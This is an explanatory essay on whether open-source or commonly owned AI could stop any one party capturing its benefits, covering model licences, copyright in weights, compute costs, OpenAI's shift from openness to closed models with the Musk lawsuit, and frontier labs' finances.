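# Could open-source or commonly owned AI stop any one party from capturing its benefits?

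## What it would mean for no one to own advanced AI

Open-source AI is AI that anyone may use, study, change and pass on, like the Linux operating system. But the handful of companies that train the strongest AI systems on sale in late 2026 keep them on machines they control and charge for access. One proposal is that advanced AI should end up open source, with no owner, so that no company, government or person can keep its profits or power for itself.

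The case for AI that no one owns is partly economic. If a capable model is free to copy, any firm with suitable machines can offer it to the public, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of hardware and electricity. A customer cut off by one provider can go to another. Chatham House, a London policy institute, similarly argues that creating a new model is prohibitively expensive but adapting an existing one often costs much less, so published models let smaller companies into a market that a few giants would otherwise divide between them. Other advocates want more than competition. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) calls for AI that is "openly accessible, collectively maintained, and governed democratically" by the people who use it and contribute to it. Competition among many sellers could easily make AI cheap without giving these people any democratic control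 over it.

### What there is to own

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that applies them. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe the file in layman's terms: matrix number 5 in layer 3 should contain the values 0.1, 1.2 and so on, through billions of entries.

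The weights are set automatically during training. A computer feeds the model text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Further rounds, using worked examples and human ratings, turn the result into a usable assistant. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference, and every answer uses some chip time and electricity. Anyone who has the weights file and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it again. Everyone else depends on someone who has both to run it for them.

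Developers keep different amounts of control over that file. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a range that starts with hosted access, where customers send requests over the internet and never see the weights. The company can change the price or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the licence may forbid some uses. At the most open end, the developer publishes the weights, code and training data and places no limits on use.

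The usual standard for calling a model "open source" is a definition from the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that also keeps the standard definition for ordinary software. It requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release data that it cannot legally share, but must describe where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered.

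Few people are entirely happy with that compromise. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe two camps in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*. One holds that training data is to a model what source code is to software, because the weights encode statistical patterns taken from the data. The other raises concerns about privacy, consent and licensing. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), some members of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes Linux, would refuse most models that pass the test because no one may redistribute the models' training data.

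The argument is somewhat academic, because well-known releases fall short of even the milder standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition asks for. Fully open models exist (Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code), but most people don't mean these models when they talk about open AI. The licence is not a reliable guide either. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have a licence that the Open Source Initiative has approved, but the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that this does not make them open source AI.

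Without the training recipe, people who hold only the weights can run the model and make small changes to it with further training. They cannot rebuild it from scratch or check that the published weights came from the training procedure the developer described. Open weights "provide only the finished artifact", according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025). The public therefore has to wait for the developer to release the next version or start again.

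### Four legal conditions

Suppose a lab publishes the weights of a strong model. A company downloads them, improves the model at its own expense and sells the improved version on closed terms. The principle that no one should own AI does not settle whether the company has done wrong, because "no owner" can mean at least four different legal conditions.

If the weights are in the public domain, the company may do as it likes with them. No one holds exclusive rights in them, just as no one now holds the copyright in the earliest Mickey Mouse cartoon. This is the only one of the four that literally has no owner.

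Under a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, the company may do the same provided it keeps the notices that credit the original. The original still has an owner, but the owner has given away nearly all their rights to it. Much of today's shared AI is licensed this way. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, had permissive licences. Another 17.8% had custom licences that list forbidden uses.

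The company would be in breach if the licence were copyleft. A copyleft licence allows copying and modification, but anyone who passes on a modified version must release it on the same terms, so that the work stays shared. Programmers devised copyleft for software, and it fits AI awkwardly. Under the most common copyleft licence, the GNU GPL, the duty to share arises when someone distributes copies, so a firm that only sells access over the internet escapes it. A variant, the AGPL, was designed to close that gap. It is also unclear what counts as a modified version. A retrained copy of the weights surely does, but a new model trained on the old one's answers (distillation) may not. Chae and colleagues list several such doubtful cases. In *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley tells its clients to expect copyleft terms in model licences only occasionally.

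In a governed commons, the members decide how a shared resource may be used and have some way of enforcing their rules, and they may well keep outsiders out. The idea owes most to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities look after fisheries, forests and groundwater that no single person owns. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes in the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that "shared resources do not manage themselves." Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, recorded 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days and trained a language model on it. Kostakis and Tympas recount that it then wrote a licence to stop anyone from using the recordings against the community. This is a commons, but it isn't open source, because the Open Source Initiative requires that use be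 allowed for "any purpose".

### Whether anyone can own weights

Permissive and copyleft licences both depend on the developer having a right to license, which it may not have. Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, argue that US copyright probably does not protect weights. Copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose the data and the method, an automated process sets the individual values. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights may be purely functional in the same way. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge the objection that courts treat literal copying of object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, as infringement even though people cannot read it, and that someone who downloads weights copies them whole. This objection weakens the second argument more than the first, because object code comes from source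 code that a programmer wrote.

Chae and colleagues confirm that no court has settled the question. On March 2, 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a dispute over an image that a machine had produced on its own. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, this left the human-author rule in place, but the case did not concern weights. The Open Source Initiative's definition allows that weights "may be free by their nature" or may need a licence to make them so. The Linux Foundation and several large companies address the uncertainty with a licence called OpenMDW. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains that it grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, so a user is covered whichever of them turns out to exist. Weights can also contain memorised passages of other people's books and articles. The US Copyright Office regards these as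 copies, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*, so outsiders may have rights in a file even if its maker has none.

If Henderson and Lemley are right, published weights are already close to the public domain in the United States. Without copyright, copyleft licences lose their force, because they rely on the threat of a copyright suit. A contract might replace them, but it binds only the people who agreed to it, and some American courts will not enforce one that forbids copying what copyright leaves free. The company in the example could then close its improved version whatever the lab had written in the licence. Abolishing property in weights would not open closed models either, because a developer can keep unpublished weights secret without copyright.

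### Free files and scarce machines

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others. Fish and train seats are rival, but a mathematical theorem is not. Goods also differ in how easily someone can withhold them from people who don't pay. Stinckwich and colleagues reproduce a table of Ostrom's that classifies goods by both properties. Food and cars are rival and easy to withhold, which makes them private goods. Fish stocks are rival and hard to withhold, which makes them common-pool resources, the goods for which communities most need rules. Streaming services are non-rival but easy to withhold, so they are club goods. Knowledge is non-rival and hard to withhold, so it is a public good.

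Model weights are non-rival, because a million people can download the same file without any of them losing the use of it. A company that keeps its model closed is choosing to restrict access, and publishing the weights would remove that restriction. But the chips that run the model are rival, since capacity used to answer one person's question is not available for another's at the same time. Electricity and the engineers who know how to keep such a system working are also rival, and all three remain so under any licence.

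Qiu and colleagues model a developer and a second firm that adapts the developer's work. They assume that greater openness moves operating costs from the developer to the adapting firm without changing the total. Let ω stand for openness, from 0 for a model the developer withholds to 1 for one that is fully open, let α be the performance of the adapted model, and let c be a constant for the cost of running it. The developer's operating cost is cα(1 − ω) and the adapting firm's is cαω, which add up to cα for any value of ω. In practice, competition among hosts may well make inference cheaper, but it is hard to see how openness could eliminate the cost.

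Tan and colleagues say that weights alone are "inert", and compare them to a library whose books are all free but whose catalogue has grown so vast that nobody can find anything without hiring a guide. The books are still a public good, but reading them has become closer to a club good. Developers who work with open models commonly run into this difficulty. When Mozilla surveyed 1,411 developers about obstacles to using open models, the most common complaint, at 27%, was the high cost of infrastructure or compute, the processing power used for training and inference.

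### Profit and power

The capture that the proposal is supposed to prevent could also mean centralised control over AI or a monopoly on its benefits. Chatham House warns of both. The two often go together, but one can exist without the other.

Linux shows that profit can concentrate in a few companies even when no one owns the product. Volunteers wrote much of it under a copyleft licence, and anyone can still get it for free. The largest technology companies came to run their data centres on it. Kostakis and Tympas complain that these companies grew rich on such software while many contributors earned nothing directly. The companies did not need to make Linux proprietary, because they owned the businesses that ran on it.

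A developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from them but still hold power, because it can decide what software used by millions of people will and will not say. Smith and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose open-weight model, users found, would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Anyone with the weights may try to train that refusal out, which is an advantage over a closed model, but few people have the skill and the compute. Equal rights to the weights also do not give everyone equal power, because a government or company with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies.

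### Five questions for any case

The question of whether open or commonly owned AI would stop any one party from capturing its benefits can be split into five smaller questions, which apply equally to a company's giveaway, a public project or a law.

1. Who pays for training? Someone has to buy the compute before there is anything to share, and a funder who then gives the weights away forgoes the usual means of earning the money back.

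2. Is the model released, and does it stay available? Once copies are out, the developer cannot recall them; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible. The next version is another matter. RedMonk's *open weight models* (2026) classes 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some fashion, but notes that developers change their terms from one version to the next. OpenAI eventually opened GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and released open models again in 2025. An old model that stays free forever is worth less each year if its successors are closed.

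3. Who can run and improve it? This depends on hardware and skill, and also on whether the developer has published the training recipe or only the result.

4. Where do the profits go? A free model may still make money for somebody, as Linux did, and that somebody need not be the developer.

5. Is the harm tolerable? Anyone who holds the weights can strip out a model's safeguards, and the developer can neither see it happen nor stop it. Smith and colleagues suggest judging a release by its marginal risk, that is, by what it adds to the dangers that closed models and older technology already pose. The answer may differ from one model to the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows that some models might enable acute misuse if their developers published the weights, and that others might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers did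 not. A single model could do both.

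## OpenAI: a promise of openness and its withdrawal

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as an attempt to build AI that would be close to ownerless. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he suggested a project whose technology "belongs to the world" through a nonprofit. That December the two men and a group of researchers announced OpenAI, with $1 billion in pledges.

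In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and that a nonprofit could "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Its specific commitments were softer. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world, but it did not promise to release every model. The original wording may have been more cautious than the version on OpenAI's website today. A copy posted the same day by Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, has "as is possible safely" rather than "as possible", as does the passage in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

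Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and that people who adapted it would not have to share their versions. In licensing terms, that is a permissive release.

Levy asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and that together they contain the bad ones, so "many, many AIs" would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He was afraid of a single AI far more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or fell into the wrong hands. Musk agreed that many AIs were probably better than a few. Mark Zuckerberg later made a similar case for Meta's models. The argument assumes that the many AIs are roughly equal in strength and that defence is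 not much harder than attack, but publishing software guarantees neither condition.

### The early objections

Alexander thought the founders should have worried instead about "Dr. Amoral", who means no harm but wants to finish first and doesn't check whether the AI is safe. The rival, Dr. Good, is slower because he tests everything. He can win only by starting far enough ahead, perhaps because the best researchers all join the careful side. If he publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the testing and switch the AI on first, so open source lets the least careful developer determine how fast AI advances.

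How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves and whether people can control it. Alexander granted that if AI improves gradually, many people will end up with comparable systems, and then OpenAI's plan makes sense. But he took seriously the possibility of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability within weeks. There would then be little time between the first useful AI and the point when nobody was in charge, so it would hardly matter how many people had a copy. Altman and Levy had also talked about who would *use* a superhuman AI, as though it would do what its user wanted. Alexander expected that making AI do so would require long testing on weaker systems, and publication takes away the time for that testing.

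He also doubted that monopoly was bad enough to justify the risk. Microsoft had once seemed certain to dominate computing, but Apple and Google overtook it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and governments can break up or regulate a company that grows too strong. If an AI could overpower a government before anyone reacted, that would be a hard takeoff, in which case it would be dangerous to have already given malicious people the research.

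So far AI has improved quickly, but through a long series of models. That is closer to Alexander's gradual case, though it does not rule out a jump later. He probably worried too little about monopoly. A company can hold great power for years before a competitor or regulator catches up, and his examples were of software that ran on cheap home computers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a more qualified view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (technical report 2016, journal version 2017). He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short run, because people can use published work for the cost of copying it and researchers can build on one another's results.

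Bostrom worried about the long run because of racing between developers. A leading developer that is a year ahead of the next can spend several months on safety tests, or accept a safeguard that makes its system somewhat weaker, and still win. If it publishes its code and methods, the others may be only weeks behind, and it will lose its lead if a precaution takes longer than that. Bostrom's argument is harder to dismiss than Alexander's because it doesn't depend on a hard takeoff or an unusually reckless rival. It also doesn't apply to every kind of openness. He thought that sharing safety techniques and being open about goals looked good in both the short and the long run.

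Bostrom accepted that openness might make a small group less likely to monopolise AI's benefits. He thought the overall verdict on openness could depend on whose interests count. People alive now gain from getting useful AI sooner, while someone who gives equal weight to future generations has more reason to accept delay for safety.

Others thought publication was only part of the problem. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early critical essay, argued that OpenAI had made a race more likely just by becoming a credible rival to Google's DeepMind, and that sharing its results would create more rivals. Withholding the results would remove only the second danger.

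The computer scientist Bill Hibbard defended open source in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted public opinion to turn against large, secret AI projects, and he argued that the amount of computing needed for the first human-level AI was relevant to fears of a fast takeoff. If the hardware is expensive enough, a careless person who downloads the software is not much of a threat. But expensive hardware also weakens the founders' argument, because most of the "many" who were supposed to restrain a bad actor could not run the strongest AI either.

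### From publishing to selling

A correspondent sent Alexander's essay to Musk and asked for counter-arguments. On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's research director Ilya Sutskever replied to Musk, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman, largely accepting the objection. He wrote that if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware (Willison, 2024). It would therefore "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was fine not to share the science. For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup", Fortune (2024) reported when OpenAI released the emails eight years later.

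OpenAI's public wording also moved away from openness. The 2015 announcement referred to distributing AI itself, but an early page on OpenAI's website, from when it had 60 research and engineering staff, gave the mission as spreading the *benefits* of artificial general intelligence (AGI) widely. A company can share benefits through cheap subscriptions or charitable grants without giving anyone else the model's weights.

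By 2017 the founders were convinced that they needed a for-profit arm to raise capital and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, a small part of the $1 billion pledged. Musk agreed on the need for a for-profit and wanted to run it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails*. OpenAI says the others refused because no individual should have absolute control, as reported in The Independent's *OpenAI fight spills out into public as company releases emails*. Musk left the board in February 2018 and later wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Entrepreneur dates that email to December 2018, though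 people often place it in 2017.

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 kept the commitment to benefit everyone and avoid concentrating power unduly, but warned that safety and security concerns would probably reduce publication. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear of spam and fake news. It released progressively larger versions over the next nine months and the complete weights in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2019 it had also set up a "capped-profit" company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

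OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, as a paid service in 2020. It gave three reasons for not releasing the weights: sales would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and it could cut off abusers of a hosted service. Microsoft bought an exclusive licence to the underlying model a few months later. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it stopped publishing even the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety.

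OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Altman had said in January, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open weights. Before the release, OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and judged that the resulting model stayed below its threshold for high risk. It did not release the training data or the full training code, so the models are open-weight but not open source. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model with closed weights.

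In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept formal control and about 26% of the shares. Microsoft had 27%, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns, which ended the 2019 promise that profits above a limit would go to the nonprofit.

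### Cost, safety or profit

In a private email written when OpenAI had nothing to sell, Sutskever gave safety as a reason for being less open, so it was not invented later as an excuse. Safety also explains the staged release of GPT-2 fairly well, because OpenAI published the weights once the feared misuse failed to appear. It explains the withholding of GPT-3 much less well, because OpenAI has since released the weights of gpt-oss, a far more capable model, but never those of GPT-3.

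OpenAI turned to investors because donors had supplied roughly $135 million over several years and the founders thought they needed billions. Frontier training has become far more expensive since. But a high training cost does not by itself force a developer to keep its weights private. A company that makes its money from advertising or chips can pay for a model and give it away. OpenAI had no other business, so once it had promised investors a return, it had to make money from its models. The argument that few people could run GPT-3 doesn't justify secrecy either, since other firms could have hosted it.

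Commercial interest best explains why the models stayed closed. It fits OpenAI's exclusive licence to Microsoft, its silence about GPT-4's design and its choice to open models weaker than the ones it sold. A note that Brockman wrote to himself in late 2017, quoted by Bloomberg Government, also gives some evidence of private intentions. He wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and added that if they became a for-profit three months later, "it was a lie". Most likely, OpenAI started selling its models to cover its costs and then kept them closed to protect that business, while sincere concerns about safety also favoured keeping them closed. Even the early openness had partly served OpenAI's own interests, since Sutskever valued it for hiring.

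### What a founding promise binds

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that he had donated about $38 million, the figure used at trial, on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. If so, the donations might have created a charitable trust, which legally requires the recipient to use a gift for the purpose the donor specified. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had no conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why anyone would put in tens of millions without a written contract, Musk's lawyer answered that the relationship was "built on trust".

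It was also unclear who could enforce such a promise. In the United States, that is mainly up to state attorneys general. California's attorney general refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, according to OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The judge ruled that he could not seek remedies for the nonprofit, according to a later filing by OpenAI (2026). But in January 2026 she let him go to trial over the conditions he said he had attached to his own gifts.

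On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) noted that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promise. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an analysis from the University of Western Australia, concludes that relying on private individuals is a poor way to hold nonprofits to their purposes.

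A time limit of this kind makes a promise of openness especially hard to enforce. OpenAI withdrew from its promise in small, public steps over several years, each with a plausible reason. Donors who waited until the change was unmistakable risked suing too late, but a lawsuit in 2019 over the withholding of the full GPT-2 model would have looked unreasonable by November, when OpenAI released it.

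Even a timely suit would have had to rely on vague wording. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation committed it to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable", and left OpenAI to decide when that was. The licences on GPT-2 and gpt-oss are much firmer, but they don't cover those models' successors.

A donor who wanted a firmer commitment could have asked for a signed agreement to publish each model's weights by a fixed date. That would have made a breach easy to identify and given the donor a clear right to sue. It would probably also have deterred the investors who paid for GPT-3 and GPT-4, so OpenAI might have kept its promise but only had models that few people wanted to use.

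## What a frontier model costs, and who has paid

In 2018 Musk told OpenAI's leaders that the project needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI's president later testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and keeps their weights private, published detailed accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth of OpenAI's spending at about threefold a year. Anyone who wants AI at this level to have no owner needs to explain who would pay for it.

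### From GPT-4 to billion-dollar runs

Developers rarely disclose what a model cost to train, so outsiders have to estimate it. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the chips, energy and staff behind the best-known models. They spread the price of the hardware over its useful life and counted only the part each model used up. On this basis, the final training run cost about $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that continued, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

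According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, hardware makes up 47–67% of the cost of developing a model and research staff 29–49%, when the estimate includes experiments and researchers' pay. Energy accounts for only 2–6%, so cheap electricity gives a country little advantage in training a model, though it may make running the model cheaper.

The forecast has held up fairly well. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to track the cost of the most expensive training run, and finds that the record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026. That means the record has about doubled each year for a little over three years, which is the bottom of the range that Cottier and colleagues gave. At that rate, a single run would pass a billion dollars around the end of 2027. The true record may be higher than the database shows, since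 companies have become more secretive about their largest models.

Developers kept paying for larger training runs because they had good reason to expect better models in return. A 2020 paper on "scaling laws" had shown that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its size, training data and compute increase. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the paper (Hobart, 2026, *Understanding Anthropic*), and they left OpenAI to start the company ten months after publishing it.

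### The arithmetic of a training run

A common approximation gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, usually a word or part of one. Predicting a token takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any given token, and for these the formula counts only the "active" parameters.

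Here is an illustrative example. Suppose a model has 42 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on an assumed 30 trillion tokens.

1. The run needs 6 × (42 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²), or about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take 1.89 × 10¹⁰ seconds, which is 5.25 million chip-hours. Ten thousand such chips would finish in about 22 days.
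3. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs about $13 million.

The assumed speed is somewhat optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same kind of calculation for Chinese developers. The chips have a theoretical peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training achieves only 15–35% of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. They also assume a rental price between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. With those figures, the example costs between $9 million and $42 million. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes. That stage uses chips less efficiently because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them.

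### The rest of the research budget

Figures like $42 million, which sounds affordable for a mid-sized government or a rich foundation, leave out the cost of most of the work of developing a frontier model. People often cite such figures to argue that anyone can afford frontier AI.

Before a developer starts the final training run, it has to decide on the model's design, the mixture of training data and hundreds of smaller settings. It tests ideas on small models, then the promising ones on larger models, because some improvements disappear with size. It also uses existing models to write training data and trains some models that it never releases. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work.

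Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it (9.6% by their more exact figures) went on the final training runs of models it released. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax. These ratios are rough, and MiniMax's depends heavily on a guess about one video model.

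If the final run in the example took a tenth of the developer's research compute, the full compute bill would be about $130 million, not counting salaries. Outsiders can't tell how much of that would go on failed experiments, because companies don't report them separately. Failed experiments still have some value, since the developer learns what to leave out.

A company can skip many of these experiments by copying what has already worked. It can read published papers, study a rival's model or train on that model's answers. Denain and Wu suggest that such copying might explain MiniMax's higher ratio. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's ratio looks similar to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether copying explains the difference.

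The cost of failed experiments is an argument for a commons. The leading labs all keep their results secret, so they presumably each pay for many of the same failures. A shared laboratory would need to run each of those experiments only once. But a company that shared its results while its rivals kept theirs secret would save them money and get nothing back.

Epoch AI has compared the spending of three developers. The Anthropic figures come from press reports published before the prospectus, and the figures for the other two come from the companies' filings.

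| Millions of US dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Running models for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and everything else | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |

MiniMax spent about six dollars for every dollar it earned, and Z.ai spent nearly twelve. Both have published the weights of most of their models, which may have lost them some sales, but they were also young companies with few customers.

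### Anthropic's accounts

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Its operating loss was $693 million, which implies that compute and infrastructure made up about 53% of its operating costs. Its widely reported net loss of $80.7 billion included a $72.4 billion accounting charge from revaluing investors' claims on the company. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) put the 2025 loss at $42 billion, of which $34 billion was also an accounting charge.

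Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic earned 67 cents for every dollar of infrastructure costs in the last quarter of 2025, and about two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. Hobart notes that the company made an operating profit of 8% that quarter, even after counting the shares it gives to staff.

Investors paid for Anthropic's early models, but customers have paid for most of its spending since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. It has therefore used only about $10 billion of that money since its founding, roughly what it now spends on compute in three months. OpenAI also relies on customers, though perhaps not as much. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put its annualized revenue in August 2026 at just over $40 billion, less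 than the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute.

Most of the cost lies ahead. Anthropic told investors that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", and it has signed contracts for future capacity. Tully puts their total at $630 billion. Anthropic must pay 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the machines, and this is about eleven times its current yearly spending. Other estimates of the total range from $542–567 billion (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to about $800 billion (Mowshowitz), probably because they count different leases and options.

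These contracts make it very hard for Anthropic to release its best models openly, even if its founders wanted to. It has promised to pay its suppliers out of future sales, and giving the models away would put those sales at risk.

Anthropic rents nearly all its machines, and spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of its computing. According to Forlini, they have also invested in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. They don't necessarily get a say in running it, because the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Banks and other institutions lend money for some of the chips. Epoch AI found that they lend partly because Broadcom and Google, which benefit when Anthropic buys more hardware, help guarantee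 the payments.

Capital spending by the largest cloud companies was on course to reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical AI data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build. Much of this capacity will run models for customers, so only part of its cost goes towards creating them. But a public project to train a frontier model would have to compete for the same chips.

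### Why a free model cannot pay for itself

The cost of developing a model is a fixed cost: it is the same whether one person uses the result or a billion do. Call it F. Serving customers adds a further cost, c, for each unit of use. If the developer charges a price p and sells q units, it recovers its investment only when

q × (p − c) ≥ F

A developer with closed weights can keep p above c because no one else can sell the same model. If it publishes the weights, competing hosts that have no F to recover push p down towards c, and the left side of the inequality shrinks towards zero, however popular the model is.

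Customers paid Anthropic $4.5 billion in 2025, and running the models for them cost $2.7 billion. The remaining $1.8 billion went towards $4.1 billion of research compute, and investors covered the rest. If Anthropic had published its weights, rivals could have offered the same models for little more than $2.7 billion. Customers might have saved well over a billion dollars that year, but their payments would have left almost nothing for developing the next model.

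This account is somewhat idealised. A developer may run its own model more cheaply than others can, and some customers will pay extra to buy from the model's developer. It can also sell access for several months before releasing the weights. These advantages would leave it with some margin, but probably a much smaller one than a company with sole control would have.

Closed developers face a milder version of the same problem when someone else gives away a model nearly as good as theirs. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe investors' fear that such models will turn AI into a commodity and destroy the leading labs' profits, but they think the danger is smaller than it looks. If they are wrong, open models would reduce both the profit that any one company can capture and the money available to train the closed models that open developers learn from.

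### Other reasons to pay

If a model is free, someone has to cover F for a reason other than selling the model. The cases so far suggest five ways this can happen.

A company may pay for a model and give it away because it owns a **complement**, a product that gains value when models are cheap. Sellers of chips or cloud services do well when many people run AI, no matter whose it is, and Meta, which makes its money from advertising, gave its models away for years on similar reasoning. Epoch AI lists cloud services and advertising among the indirect ways China's leading AI firms earn money from their models. Companies with this motive can spend very large sums, but only as long as they believe that giving models away helps their main business. The profits also go to that business.

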